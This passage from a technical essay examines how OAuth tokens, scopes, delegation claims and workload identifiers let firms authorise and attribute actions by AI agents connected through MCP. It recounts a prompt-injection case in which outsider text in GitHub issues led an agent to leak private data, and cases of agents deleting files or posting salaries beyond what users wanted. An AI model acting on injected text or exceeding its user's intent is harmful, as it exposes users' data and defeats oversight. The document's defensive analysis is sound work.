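It also changes what the approval is evidence of. If Maria's firm had connected the file server this way, the grant would reflect a policy for everyone in her role, perhaps set months before she typed "tidy". The administrator would be responsible for the access and Maria for the instruction, but neither would have decided to delete forty files. Her assistant might also be connected to servers she would never have chosen, so a mistake could affect more systems. The identity provider can't detect when a tool call differs from what anyone intended, because it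 takes no part in the calls.

### The GitHub demonstration

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that an agent with valid access can act far outside the user's wishes. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent connected to GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, through GitHub's official MCP server. The user's account held a public repository (a project's collection of files) and several private ones. The user asked the agent to look at the open issues, or problem reports, in the public repository. Anyone can write these reports, and text from an outsider led the agent to fetch and publish private data, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad.

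Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code. The agent used access that the user had granted, so checking the token would have revealed nothing wrong. But the user had only asked the agent to look at some problem reports. By default, the host prompted the user to confirm each tool call, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that careful checking could have prevented the disclosure. The researchers suspected, however, that many users choose "always allow".

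An agent can disclose information against its user's wishes without an attacker being involved. The identity vendor Okta retells a scenario from the OpenID Foundation's paper on agents, in which a chief financial officer uses her own credentials to connect an agent to a shared chat channel. When a junior analyst asks about the pay budget, the agent posts executive salaries to everyone in the channel. The access check succeeds because the officer is entitled to read the salary files, but she didn't ask the question and wouldn't want that answer posted.

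### Is the user answerable?

After an incident, a firm or a software supplier may argue that the token was valid and in scope, so the user is answerable for the action. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The token was valid when the action took place.
2. The action was within the token's scope.
3. The user approved that scope.
4. Whoever approves a scope approves every action within it.
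5. A user is answerable for every action she approves.

The server can check that a bearer token is valid, but a valid token doesn't prove that Maria's own assistant sent the request. The server's operator decides which actions a scope label covers. Unless the approval page said that "files:write" included deletion, Maria couldn't have known that it did. The operator can also change what the label covers later, and the Model Context Protocol lists doing so without notice among common mistakes.

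The user has not approved the scope herself when an administrator approved it for her, or when a confused-deputy attack keeps the approval page from appearing.

The fourth premise is likely to draw the most disagreement. Sharma and colleagues give a counterexample: a spending limit of $500 doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user told it to pay $100. A defender could reply that people routinely take responsibility for a whole class of actions. Someone who lends out a company card accepts some risk in how the borrower will use it, and Maria knew that she was giving write access to software that makes mistakes. This is a fair reason to hold her answerable for granting the access, especially if she ignored a narrower grant that was available, but it doesn't show that she decided on the deletions. To establish that, the firm needs her instruction and the steps the assistant took, neither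 of which is in the token.

Even if Maria had approved each deletion, others might share responsibility, such as the developer whose assistant interpreted "tidy" as "delete" or the operator who bundled deletion with editing. In the GitHub case, the outsider who wrote the text bears much of the responsibility. The argument can support holding the user partly responsible, but nobody can determine the user's share from the token.

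### Narrower scopes

The simplest remedy is to divide the scopes more finely. In the GitHub case that Parkinson and colleagues work through, an older type of GitHub token with the broad "repo" scope gives an agent some 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, across all the user's repositories. Summarising the issues of one repository takes two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would have prevented the disclosure, but the user's next task might be to repair a failing build, which requires write access. Narrow scopes therefore lead to more interruptions, which contribute to fatigue.

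Choosing the narrowest scope is also difficult. For every method of 517 programming interfaces, Google lists scopes that are each sufficient on their own and leaves the choice to the developer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines these lists and similar ones from Microsoft. There is no single narrowest choice when two scopes are each sufficient but neither contains the other, as can happen. Agents don't reliably choose well either. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a needlessly powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

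Much of the danger to files comes from a few kinds of action, which finer scopes can separate. A "files:delete" scope would have stopped Maria's assistant at the first deletion and sent her to an approval page, with little extra work for the server's operator. Sharma and colleagues consider finer scopes not worth pursuing because no fixed label can express "a quarter of my balance", and they are right about amounts and computed values.

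### Rich authorisation requests

RFC 9396 lets a client send a structured description of the access it wants, in a field called authorization_details. For Maria's folder, modelled on the standard's own file example, one entry could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "files.example/folder-access",
  "locations": ["mcp.files.example"],
  "permissions": [
    { "path": "/projects/alder",
      "access": ["read", "move"] },
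    { "path": "/projects/alder/temp",
      "access": ["read", "move", "delete"] }
  ]
}
```

The authorisation server shows these details to Maria and, if she agrees, makes them available to the MCP server, which must enforce them. The assistant could then delete temporary files but not drafts. Anyone examining the grant later could also see much more precisely what she had approved.

Detailed authorisation requests mainly add design work. As Lodderstedt and colleagues set out, somebody must define each type of request, decide how to show it to users, and program the resource server to apply it. An authorisation server must reject unknown types, so a general-purpose assistant needs the type definitions for every service it uses. RFC 9396 defines no way to look up their structure. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes one but is still a draft. There is also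 no standard way to tell whether one request covers more access than another, which makes step-up harder than with simple labels. Detailed requests can also expose personal data, such as account numbers, as they pass through the browser. RFC 9396 is not among the standards that the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules build on.

Rich requests don't solve the timing problem, because the assistant must know which paths it needs before it asks. If it learns this only during the task, it has to ask again.

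### Approval of single actions

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) allows software to ask for approval while the user is elsewhere. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, designed it for cases such as a bank teller who needs a customer to confirm her identity. If Maria's assistant used it before deleting anything, the exchange would go like this:

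1. The assistant sends the authorisation server a request that identifies Maria and the scopes it wants.
2. The server returns a request number and contacts Maria's phone.
3. Maria approves or refuses on the phone. If she does neither, the request expires.
4. If she approves, the assistant receives an access token, either by asking the server for it or by having the server deliver it.

Maria now decides just before the action happens, but she may still not see what the action is. The request can include a binding message, a short text on her screen that mainly shows that the prompt on her phone belongs to the request on the other device. The core standard makes this message optional, but the profile that the identity scheme ConnectID (2026) uses for sharing identity details requires it as a readable statement of purpose. Approval produces an ordinary token, which may work for several calls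 before it expires. The client can tie the token to a particular deletion by including authorization_details in the CIBA request, but this works only if the MCP server enforces them.

With CIBA, the assistant must wait until Maria answers, and she would probably scrutinise forty separate prompts less carefully as they went on. A single approval for a list of forty files is likely to work better. Hyrax reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but approve nearly all individual prompts. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands, but the difference suggests that people do read the plans.

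### Policy checks at each call

Another option is to check every call against rules that depend on its details. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that examine the request's parameters, the agent's identity and the circumstances before an action runs. Invariant Labs, which sells such a product, suggests a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. A rule for Maria's server might require approval before an assistant deletes more than five files in an hour.

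Li and colleagues built a checker called ConLeash that sits between the host and the MCP server. When the agent first searches a folder, the user can allow searches in that folder only, and ConLeash prompts again if the agent goes beyond it. In a test on 984 recorded sequences of calls, it let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded what the user had allowed. It added a negligible delay of about 8 milliseconds per step. On 50 real sessions, it detected 278 of the 291 calls that exceeded the user's permission. Of 16 people who tried it, 15 preferred it to ordinary prompts. However, someone has to maintain the rules, and because ConLeash runs on the user's side, the server's operator can't assume it is there.

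Sharma and colleagues' system, PAuth, puts the check at the servers and treats the user's written task as the authorisation. Each server uses a language model to work out in advance which call the task implies, and refers any other call to the user. In their benchmark, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. However, every server needs a language model and a copy of the user's task, which may contain information the server would otherwise never receive.

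PAuth also assumes that the task is unambiguous, but "tidy this folder" is ambiguous. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and suggest that the agent state its interpretation and have the user confirm it before work starts. This would have given Maria a chance to object to the deletions before 14:05.

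## Delegation and impersonation

If the assistant had stated its plan and Maria had confirmed it, the firm would know what she wanted. The firm would still need the identities that reached the server to find out who deleted the files. The assistant's request carries only Maria's identity in impersonation, but both hers and the assistant's in delegation.

### What the terms mean

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines impersonation and delegation using two parties, A and B. When A impersonates B, A has all of B's rights within some defined context and is "indistinguishable from B in that context", so a service that receives A's token cannot tell that A is acting rather than B. When B delegates to A, A keeps a separate identity, and it is explicit that A acts as B's representative. A party can also act purely on its own behalf, in which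 case neither term applies.

These definitions depend on what the receiving service can see, so they differ a little from everyday usage. Impersonation need not involve deceit, since an authorisation server may deliberately issue an impersonation token with Maria's knowledge, and may limit it to certain scopes, a short period or a single use. A delegation token, which carries both identities, can permit exactly the same deletions, but it lets the service tell the two parties apart. The service can then record both and treat them differently, for instance by letting Maria delete files herself but refusing when an assistant asks on her behalf.

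### The same deletion in the log

Suppose that the MCP server writes a line for each file it deletes and copies into it every identity in the token. Here is a token that names only Maria, followed by the log line:

```
{
  "iss": "login.firm.example",
  "sub": "u-4821",
  "aud": "mcp.files.example",
  "scope": "files:read files:write",
  "exp": 1796137200
}

14:05:12 DELETE /projects/alder/draft-03 user=u-4821
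```

An investigator can conclude only that somebody presented a valid token about Maria. It could have been the assistant, Maria using another program, or a thief with a copy of the token. This is impersonation, and the sample impersonation token that Jones and colleagues give has the same five fields. Bertocci's profile for access tokens requires a client ID, so it would rule out this token, but OAuth doesn't require authorisation servers to follow that profile.

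The next token adds the client ID:

```
{
  "iss": "login.firm.example",
  "sub": "u-4821",
  "aud": "mcp.files.example",
  "client_id": "tidy-assistant",
  "scope": "files:read files:write",
  "exp": 1796137200
}

14:05:12 DELETE /projects/alder/draft-03 user=u-4821
         client=tidy-assistant
```

Now the investigator knows which registered application requested the token. Unless somebody stole the token, that rules out Maria's other applications. It doesn't show that the language model chose the deletion, because the application might also have a delete button, and clicking it would produce the same log line.

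The last of the three names the assistant in the actor claim:

```
{
  "iss": "login.firm.example",
  "sub": "u-4821",
  "aud": "mcp.files.example",
  "client_id": "tidy-assistant",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-folder-tidy" },
  "scope": "files:read files:write",
  "exp": 1796137200
}

14:05:12 DELETE /projects/alder/draft-03 user=u-4821
         client=tidy-assistant actor=agent-folder-tidy
```

This is delegation. The investigator can conclude that the firm's authorisation server issued the token for the agent to use on Maria's behalf. If the application uses a different token for Maria's own clicks, the log also separates her actions from the agent's. The log still doesn't show that she asked for the deletion, and "agent-folder-tidy" may not identify a program precisely. Someone could also have stolen the token, as with any bearer token.

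All this assumes the server logs what it receives. A server that copies only the subject field would write the first line for all three tokens. RFC 8693 regulates how a server may use the actor claim in access decisions, but doesn't require the server to log the claim.

### An agent with its own account

Now suppose that the firm runs a tidying agent every night, with no user present. The agent uses the client credentials grant, and Bertocci's profile recommends that the subject field then identify the client:

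```
{
  "iss": "login.firm.example",
  "sub": "nightly-tidy",
  "aud": "mcp.files.example",
  "client_id": "nightly-tidy",
  "scope": "files:read files:write",
  "exp": 1796180400
}

02:00:07 DELETE /projects/alder/draft-03 user=nightly-tidy
         client=nightly-tidy
```

The investigator can conclude that software acted under its own account. The token contains nothing about who set up the job or who is responsible for it, so the firm must keep that information elsewhere. The log is also slightly misleading, because the "user" is a program. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that deployments put people, service accounts and AI agents in the same subject field, with no standard label to tell them apart.

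Giving an agent its own account causes more trouble when a person started the work. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a large organisation with dozens of internal MCP servers. Some had no authentication and others shared one API key among all callers. Each server had its own way of logging, if it logged at all. To find out which user had called which tool, and on whose behalf, staff had to match incompatible logs from a dozen systems.

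The organisation put a gateway in front of all the servers. Some of the systems behind it accept only a service account, which belongs to software. When an employee uses such a system through an AI application, the gateway identifies her, checks that she may use the service account, and only then forwards the call with the account's credential. Without this check, she could use the service account to do things she isn't allowed to do herself, which is another form of the confused-deputy problem.

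The gateway's audit record contains both the employee and the service account, but the system behind the gateway receives only the service account's identity. If Maria's MCP server called the storage service this way, the forty deletions would appear in the storage log under a service account, and the firm would need the gateway's record to connect them to her. Kumar and colleagues later added token exchange for agents acting on a user's behalf, because the audit log had to show both the user and the agent.

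### Does the client ID already do this?

The actor claim may be unnecessary, since the second token already has one field for Maria and another for the assistant. An agent can register as an OAuth client and receive its own token. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, therefore seems to go too far in arguing that unmodified OAuth forces agents either to replay the user's token or to rely on broad static API keys. South accepts either the actor claim or azp, a field that normally holds a client ID, to name the agent. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) also treats the agent as an OAuth client.

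The client ID separates the agent from the user if the firm registers one client for each agent, uses that registration for nothing else, and requires the client to authenticate with its own credentials. The token must also go directly to the service that writes the log. A firm that builds both its assistant and its MCP server can meet these conditions. An actor claim would then add little for a single agent calling a single server.

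McGuinness calls this arrangement implicit delegation, because the service infers the agent from the client, and describes where it fails. A platform may run several agents under one registration, so "tidy-assistant" could refer to an agent that sorts files or to one that answers mail. A request may also pass through an intermediary. If the MCP server obtains a new token for the storage service, the client ID field will normally identify the MCP server, as the client that requested the token, rather than the assistant. Finally, when a token passes between companies, the recipient may not know what the client ID refers to.

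An individual draft by McGuinness from April 2026 separates three fields. The subject is the party whose authority the agent uses, the client ID is the software registration, and the actor claim is the party making the request. The draft keeps them separate because the client and the actor can be different programs. In its example, the client is a travel assistant but the actor is a concierge bot from another provider, so a service that took the client ID as the agent's identity would blame the wrong program. The draft also adds a label for the kind of actor, such as "ai_agent".

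Even an informative client ID may never reach the log. A server can validate a token without looking at the client ID, so its developers may never write code that reads it. If the token is opaque and the server looks it up with the authorisation server, the reply may omit the client ID. Zhou and colleagues found that many MCP servers use static keys or no authentication, so those servers have no client ID to read.

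An actor claim doesn't solve this by itself, since a server that ignores one field can ignore another. McGuinness proposes letting a server announce in its metadata that it requires an actor claim for delegated access. The server would then have to reject delegated requests without one, unless it could get the same information by looking up the token.

### Token exchange step by step

To get a token with an actor claim, a client can use the procedure that gives RFC 8693 its title. It sends the authorisation server one or two existing tokens and asks for a new one. For Maria's assistant, the procedure would go like this:

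1. The assistant obtains a token about Maria. In the exchange this is the subject token, which identifies the party on whose behalf the assistant asks.
2. The assistant authenticates as itself and obtains a token about itself, the actor token.
3. It sends both to the authorisation server, along with the service it wants to reach and the scope it wants.
4. The authorisation server validates both tokens and, in most deployments, also authenticates the client that sent them.
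5. The server decides whether this assistant may act for Maria with this access.
6. If so, it issues a new token. When its policy calls for both identities, it copies the subject of Maria's token into the new subject field and the subject of the assistant's token into the actor claim.

Leaving out the long prefixes that the standard puts before some values, the request in step 3 looks like this:

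```
grant_type=token-exchange
resource=mcp.files.example
scope=files:read files:write
subject_token=(the token about Maria)
subject_token_type=access_token
actor_token=(the token about the assistant)
actor_token_type=jwt
```

The actor claim's value as evidence depends on the decision in step 5, which the standard leaves almost entirely to the authorisation server. Maria's token can contain an optional field, may_act, that identifies a party authorised to act for her. The server can compare this field with the actor token, but it may also apply its own rules. Jones and colleagues also leave client authentication to each deployment, but warn that without it, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

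The authorisation server also chooses whether the new token will contain both identities, even when the client sends an actor token. According to the standard, delegation is impossible without an actor token, so a client that sends only a subject token is asking to impersonate the user.

The standard's main worked example does this. A front-end service receives a user's token and exchanges it for a new one, valid for one minute, that a back-end service will accept. The front end authenticates with its own ID and secret, so the authorisation server can identify it, but it sends no actor token, and the new token names only the user. If an MCP server copied this example, Maria would appear in the storage service's log to have deleted the files herself. Making the token short-lived and restricting it to one service is good security practice, but it would not show whether Maria or the software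 had acted.

When the authorisation server does include the actor in the token, the MCP server can use it in access decisions as well as in its log. An actor claim can contain further actor claims that record earlier parties in the chain, but the MCP server must base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor. McGuinness recommends that servers check the user and the current actor as a pair. A server that checks only whether Maria may delete files would let any agent with a token about her delete them.

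The enterprise flow in which Maria's identity provider issues an ID-JAG also uses token exchange. McGuinness explains that the ID-JAG draft lets the client send an actor token but leaves the rules for checking it, and for the resulting actor claim, to later documents. A firm that adopts enterprise-managed authorisation therefore can't assume its tokens will name the agent separately from the client.

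### Naming the agent on the approval page

Token exchange takes place between programs, and RFC 8693 doesn't specify how the client should obtain the subject token or whether the user should be told about the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes naming the agent in the ordinary login instead. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF.

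The client adds a requested_actor parameter to the authorisation request it opens in Maria's browser. For her assistant, the value would be "agent-folder-tidy". The authorisation server checks that it recognises this agent and can then show Maria a page listing the application, the agent and the scopes. If she approves, the server issues an authorisation code tied to her, the client and that agent.

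The client redeems the code with its PKCE verifier and a second new parameter, actor_token, which contains a token identifying the agent. The authorisation server compares the token's subject with the agent that Maria approved. If they match, it issues an access token, which must include the actor claim. The client therefore can't get approval for one agent and then substitute another, unless it can also obtain a token identifying the approved one.

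This connects the agent's name to Maria's approval, which an exchange between programs doesn't do. However, the draft's stated aim is explicit consent, and its requirements for the page don't guarantee that. The authorisation server MAY display a page, and the page SHOULD identify the agent. A server could therefore follow the draft and issue a token with an actor claim without Maria ever seeing the agent's name. To use the token as evidence of her consent, the firm would also need to know what the page contained.

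The draft does not specify how the agent obtains its actor token. The client sends that token, which shows the authorisation server that the client had it, but not that the agent itself made the request. In a desktop assistant, the client and the agent may be parts of the same program, so there may be little real separation between them.

Senarath and Dissanayaka uploaded the latest version of the draft, 02, on 25 August 2025. In May 2025, Senarath had described a draft that named the first parameter requested_agent and defined a separate grant type, so descriptions that use that name or grant type are out of date. Version 02 expired on 26 February 2026 without a successor. It was an individual submission, and no IETF working group has adopted it. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless renewed, so the expiry doesn't mean that the IETF rejected the idea, but a firm that builds on these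 parameters can't expect other vendors' software to support them.

The on-behalf-of draft had many competitors. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher told the OAuth working group in June 2026 that people had submitted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in the previous six months, seven of them on how delegation works. The group had no agreed way to choose among them. Fletcher also argued that representing agents requires a more capable mechanism than one that identifies a single subject and a single actor. The IETF does not list the on-behalf-of draft among the presentations for the group's July sessions.

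The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is further along in the standards process. The IETF's working group on workload identity, which deals with how running programs identify themselves, adopted it and replaced it with a working-group version in September 2026. It mostly explains how to combine existing standards. Under the draft, deployments are expected to preserve the user's identity when an agent acts for them and to include it in audit trails.

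### A delegation signed by the user

In January 2025, a few months before the on-behalf-of draft first appeared, South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed a more extensive design. It builds on OpenID Connect, the login standard in which a provider vouches for a user's identity, and uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token, signed by the provider, identifies Maria as it would in an ordinary login.
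- The agent-ID token identifies the assistant. It can contain just an identifier, or also details such as the assistant's capabilities and known limitations.
- The delegation token authorises this assistant to act for Maria. She signs it herself, and it refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a hash of each.

Maria logs in to the provider and registers the assistant there. She then issues the delegation token, which can also limit access, summarise the assistant's goal and set an expiry time. A service that receives the tokens checks her signature and confirms that the delegation token refers to a valid ID token and a properly issued agent-ID token.

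This should let a third party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has granted it the necessary permissions. With the actor claim of RFC 8693, the service relies on the authorisation server's statement that the assistant may act for Maria. Here it also has a statement that Maria signed, which is stronger evidence if she controls the signing key and reads what she signs, but much weaker if the assistant's vendor holds the key and signs for her in the background.

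South and colleagues also see a legal benefit in verifiable delegation. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the law can hold people to acts that a reasonable outsider believed they had authorised, even if they had not. A service that can verify the delegation has less need to rely on appearances. South and colleagues acknowledge that it is still uncertain how the law of agency will apply to AI agents.

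The design can't force an agent to identify itself. An agent that operates a website through the user's browser may not present any of these tokens, which South describes as a common form of impersonation. A service that receives no delegation token therefore can't conclude that it is dealing with a person. The details in the agent-ID token are only as reliable as whoever supplied them, so a valid token doesn't prove that its list of an assistant's limitations is complete.

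One drawback is that the user may have to log in separately for each service. Another is that the identity provider can see which services her agents use. South and colleagues suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for the user, but this would add complexity.

They leave much of the work to the service. In one of their examples, a physician uses a text-only agent in a medical portal. The agent can't process a specialist's video assessment, and the physician overlooks the standard caveat in its diagnosis. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have asked a person to review the video, but only if its developers had written software to read that information and act on it.

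The same applies to limits on access. South and colleagues want access to be limited mainly by structured rules about files and other resources, because software can misread instructions in ordinary language. They acknowledge that when an outside service has to enforce the rules, its reliability becomes a critical point of failure. Maria could sign a delegation that excluded deletion, and the MCP server would still delete her files if its software didn't check for that restriction. Logging is also up to the service. The delegation token can include an address for audit records, but by auditability they mainly mean being able to check that nobody has altered the credentials.

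## Attribution: what the identifiers in a token and a log refer to

Even if the MCP server logs every identifier in Maria's token, none of them refers to the running copy of the assistant that deleted the forty files.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for every agent to have a unique, verifiable identifier, so that others could check which agent they are dealing with, trace an action to it afterwards, and intervene if it malfunctions. Today's tokens and logs contain several identifiers that each do part of this.

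### What each identifier covers

| Identifier | What it refers to | Who assigns it | How long it lasts | Can two agents share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ID | A person's account | The authorisation server | Usually as long as the account, though some deployments use a new value for each service or token | Yes, if they act for the same user |
| Client ID | A software registration | The authorisation server, or the developer who publishes a metadata document | From the life of one installation to many years | Yes, if they belong to the same application |
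| Workload identifier | Running software, either one copy or a group of copies | An issuer that the organisation authorises | As long as the issuer keeps that identity in use | Yes, if the issuer treats them as one workload |
| Agent name | Whatever the developer or platform labels with it | The developer, the platform or a user | Until someone changes it | Yes |
| Instance ID | One running copy of an agent | The platform that starts the copy | Until the copy stops | No, if the platform never reuses it |
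| Token ID | One token | The authorisation server | As long as the token, which is an hour in Maria's case | Yes, if they use the same token |

Agent names are easy to misread because they look informative. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory draft from August, gives a sample agent the display name "Support Triage Agent" and the identifier "7f3d9a2e". The draft prohibits using the name for attribution because it can change, and requires that the platform never change the identifier or give it to another agent. The identifier is unique only within the platform's issuer for one customer, so an audit record also needs the issuer.

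The instance ID would be the most useful identifier in the case of Maria's folder, but neither OAuth nor MCP requires one. An MCP server may issue a state handle, such as a workflow ID, which the client sends back with later calls. A server that logged these handles could group the forty deletions into one piece of work. But a handle refers to the stored work, and a different copy of the assistant could present it. MCP's guidance therefore prohibits servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity.

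### Client registration as identity

An MCP client must obtain a client ID before it can start the login. It can do so in three ways, and each would leave a different trace of the same deletion:

```
Dynamic registration   user=u-4821 client=c-58e1b07a
Metadata document      user=u-4821 client=tidy.example/client.json
Pre-registration       user=u-4821 client=tidy-assistant
```

With dynamic registration, the authorisation server can create a new ID for each installation, which may distinguish the copy on Maria's laptop from a colleague's. But if she reinstalls the assistant, it may register again under another ID, and nothing in the log connects the two. The application name in the registration doesn't reliably connect them either, because the client supplies it.

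A client ID metadata document gives the application one lasting web address as its ID. Whoever controls the address controls the document, so the ID identifies the developer much more reliably than a self-declared name does. However, every installation in every firm has the same ID. The developer can also edit the document, so an investigator who opens the address a year later may find different details from those that applied on 1 December.

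The operator decides what a pre-registered ID refers to. An ID such as "tidy-assistant" could cover the whole product, one department's installations or a single agent, and only the operator's records show which. Pre-registration can be the most precise of the three methods, but only if the operator registers each agent separately.

Because MCP has deprecated dynamic registration, client IDs will generally last longer but cover more copies of the software.

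None of the three methods identifies the instance, the model version or the instructions behind an action, because the client ID exists before the task starts and stays the same afterwards. Suppose Maria has two windows open at 14:05, one tidying the folder and one summarising it, and that the developer switched to a new model and rewrote the assistant's standing instructions the day before. Both windows have the same client ID that the assistant used the previous week, before these changes. The firm could register a new client for every run, but in the ordinary flow Maria would then have to approve each one.

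*AI Identity* notes that one agent configuration may run as thousands of instances at once. It considers model cards, in which developers describe a model's training data, intended use and test results, to be the closest thing a model has to an identity document. But a model card isn't attached to a request, so it can't show which model produced a particular deletion. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends persistent IDs that distinguish individual instances as well as agent types or models.

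### Forwarded tokens and shared accounts

What the storage service's log contains depends on the credential that the MCP server uses there.

The simplest arrangement would be token passthrough, in which the assistant sends the MCP server a token meant for the storage service and the server forwards it unchanged. MCP prohibits this, partly because of its effect on logs. The MCP server may be unable to read the token, in which case it can't tell its clients apart. The storage service's log may show the request as coming from a different source and identity rather than from the MCP server that forwarded it. The Model Context Protocol also warns that passthrough can bypass controls such as rate limits, and that a thief with a stolen token could use the server as a proxy to extract data. Kasselman and colleagues also advise against forwarding tokens.

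The argument about logs is sound, but it omits an advantage of passthrough. A forwarded token may keep Maria's user ID and the assistant's client ID in the storage log. The log would not identify the MCP server, however, so if a bug in that server turned "move" into "delete", the deletion would appear to come from the assistant.

The ban doesn't determine which credential the MCP server should use instead. Many servers use one account for all their users, which causes the opposite loss. Here is how the storage service might log the same deletion in three arrangements:

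```
Forwarded token   14:05:13 DELETE draft-03 user=u-4821 client=tidy-assistant
Shared account    14:05:13 DELETE draft-03 user=mcp-files
Exchanged token   14:05:13 DELETE draft-03 user=u-4821 client=mcp-files
```

With the shared account, neither Maria nor the assistant appears in the storage log. The firm can try to match that log to the MCP server's log by file and time. This works when one assistant is active, but becomes guesswork when several are changing the same folder and the two services' clocks differ by a second. It is impossible if the MCP server belongs to another company that won't release its log. A request number recorded by both services would make matching reliable, as long as both logs still exist.

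With token exchange, the storage log can include identifiers for both Maria and the MCP server. It includes one for the assistant only if the new token has an actor claim for the assistant and the storage service logs that claim.

Shared accounts are common partly because of how firms divide work. Carleton explains that people create agents for a channel, a project or a pipeline, but the person who creates an agent usually isn't allowed to issue credentials at the services it will use. All the agents in an installation therefore end up with one credential, and the services can't attribute an action to a particular agent.

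### The agent as a workload

Firms already have methods for identifying running software without a person's account or a shared key. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues applies them to agents in a model called AIMS (Agent Identity Management System), which treats an agent as a workload, meaning software that runs for a specific purpose. The IETF's WIMSE working group has adopted the draft and now calls it draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Version 03, the last under the old name, dates from 6 July.

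Each agent must have exactly one workload identifier, which begins with the trust domain, a group of systems under common security policies. In *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026), a companion draft, the issuer decides how much software one identifier covers. Modelled on the examples there, the firm could choose any of these for a tidying agent:

```
Role       wimse://firm.example/agent/folder-tidy
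Instance   wimse://firm.example/agent/folder-tidy/instance/1234
Code       wimse://firm.example/agent/folder-tidy/sha256/c4dbb1...
```

A role identifier stays the same when an agent restarts, but every copy of the agent shares it. An instance identifier distinguishes the copies, but complicates access rules. Services should compare the complete identifier unless their policy allows otherwise, so by default a rule that lists only the role won't match an identifier that also names an instance. A code identifier contains a hash of the program, so it changes when the developer changes the program. It may stay the same when the model changes, because many agents call a model on a vendor's servers. It also doesn't cover what the user typed.

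An identifier is just text that anyone could copy, so the agent also needs a credential to prove that the identifier belongs to it. For an agent that works for Maria, the process would go like this:

1. The firm's platform starts the agent and gathers evidence about it, such as where it runs and whether anyone has altered its software.
2. If the evidence satisfies the firm's policy, the platform issues a short-lived credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key.
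3. Maria approves the access, and the agent uses its credential to authenticate to the authorisation server.
4. The authorisation server issues an access token with Maria in the subject field and the agent in the client ID field.
5. Before the credential expires, the platform can repeat the checks and issue a new one.

The language model must not have access to these credentials, because text from an outsider could make it reveal them. Static API keys, by contrast, convey no identity, and Kasselman and colleagues consider them unsuitable for agents.

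This is much better evidence than an ordinary client ID. If the firm checks the software and protects the key, it can connect a token request to a program that passed those checks. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues also requires audit events to record at least the agent's identifier, the user it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the decision, the time, a number that links related events, and any security assessment that influenced the decision. A firm could add the model version and the instructions, but the draft doesn't require them, so an agent that met the minimum might leave no record of either.

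Not everyone in the working group accepted that agents are workloads. According to the IETF's minutes of the July 2026 meeting, one participant said the draft conflated definitions, and another asked whether software that has only a client ID and a secret is a workload. Yaron Sheffer supported the draft but raised a related problem in a June review, which Bu (2026) quotes on the group's mailing list: the model suits software a firm builds and runs itself, but a firm that rents an agent from a vendor may be unable to check the agent's software, install credentials in it or control its identity.

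Maria's firm could therefore apply AIMS fairly easily to the agent that tidies folders every night on its own servers. Applying it to her assistant would be harder if the assistant comes from an outside vendor and runs on the vendor's machines. The vendor could issue the identifier, but the firm would then depend on the vendor's account of what ran.

### When the identifiers are correct but not enough

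Suppose the vendor replaces the assistant's model at 14:03, after the task has started but before the deletions. The user ID, client ID, token ID and workload identifier stay the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* expects model developers to signal material changes, such as fine-tuning, and firms to check an agent's identity again when its model changes. In AIMS, this check would naturally happen at credential renewal, but an hourly renewal might come long after the deletions. The check would also miss the change unless the vendor had announced it.

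Giving the assistant a new identifier at 14:03 would make one task look like the work of two agents. It would be better to keep the identifier and have the host record the model version with each call. The record would show that the deletions followed the update. To find out whether the update caused them, the firm would have to run the task again with both versions. Even that might not give a clear answer, since a model can respond differently to the same request.

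Two people can also share one agent. In a chat channel, Maria's colleague Jonas asks an agent to clear out the old drafts, and Maria adds "yes, today please". A token's subject field holds only one user. If the agent uses Maria's token because she connected the agent, the log contains only her name, although Jonas started the request. If the agent uses its own account, neither name appears. Separate tokens for Maria and Jonas would help when each action has one requester and the agent picks the right token, but this deletion has two requesters. Carleton's draft, which covers agents acting on their own behalf, has an optional field for the context of the work, such as the channel's ID. An investigator could use that ID to look up who wrote what.

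Suppose the platform restarts an agent at 14:04 after a crash and issues it a new credential. A role identifier connects the work before and after the restart, but an instance identifier may change. The firm needs both identifiers, because if the deletions began only after the restart, the new copy may have lost an instruction such as "ask before deleting". AIMS requires one identifier per agent, so the firm would have to record the other elsewhere, perhaps among the credential's additional attributes.

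The opposite mistake is to give an old identifier to a new program. Rosomakho and Salowey warn that this can confuse audit trails, but they only recommend against it and let an organisation's policies allow it. Sheffer wanted retired identifiers to stay available for investigations and asked how long firms should keep them, and where. Version 03 adopted his demand to keep credentials away from the language model, but while it describes how to issue and renew credentials, it still doesn't describe how to retire an agent's identifier.

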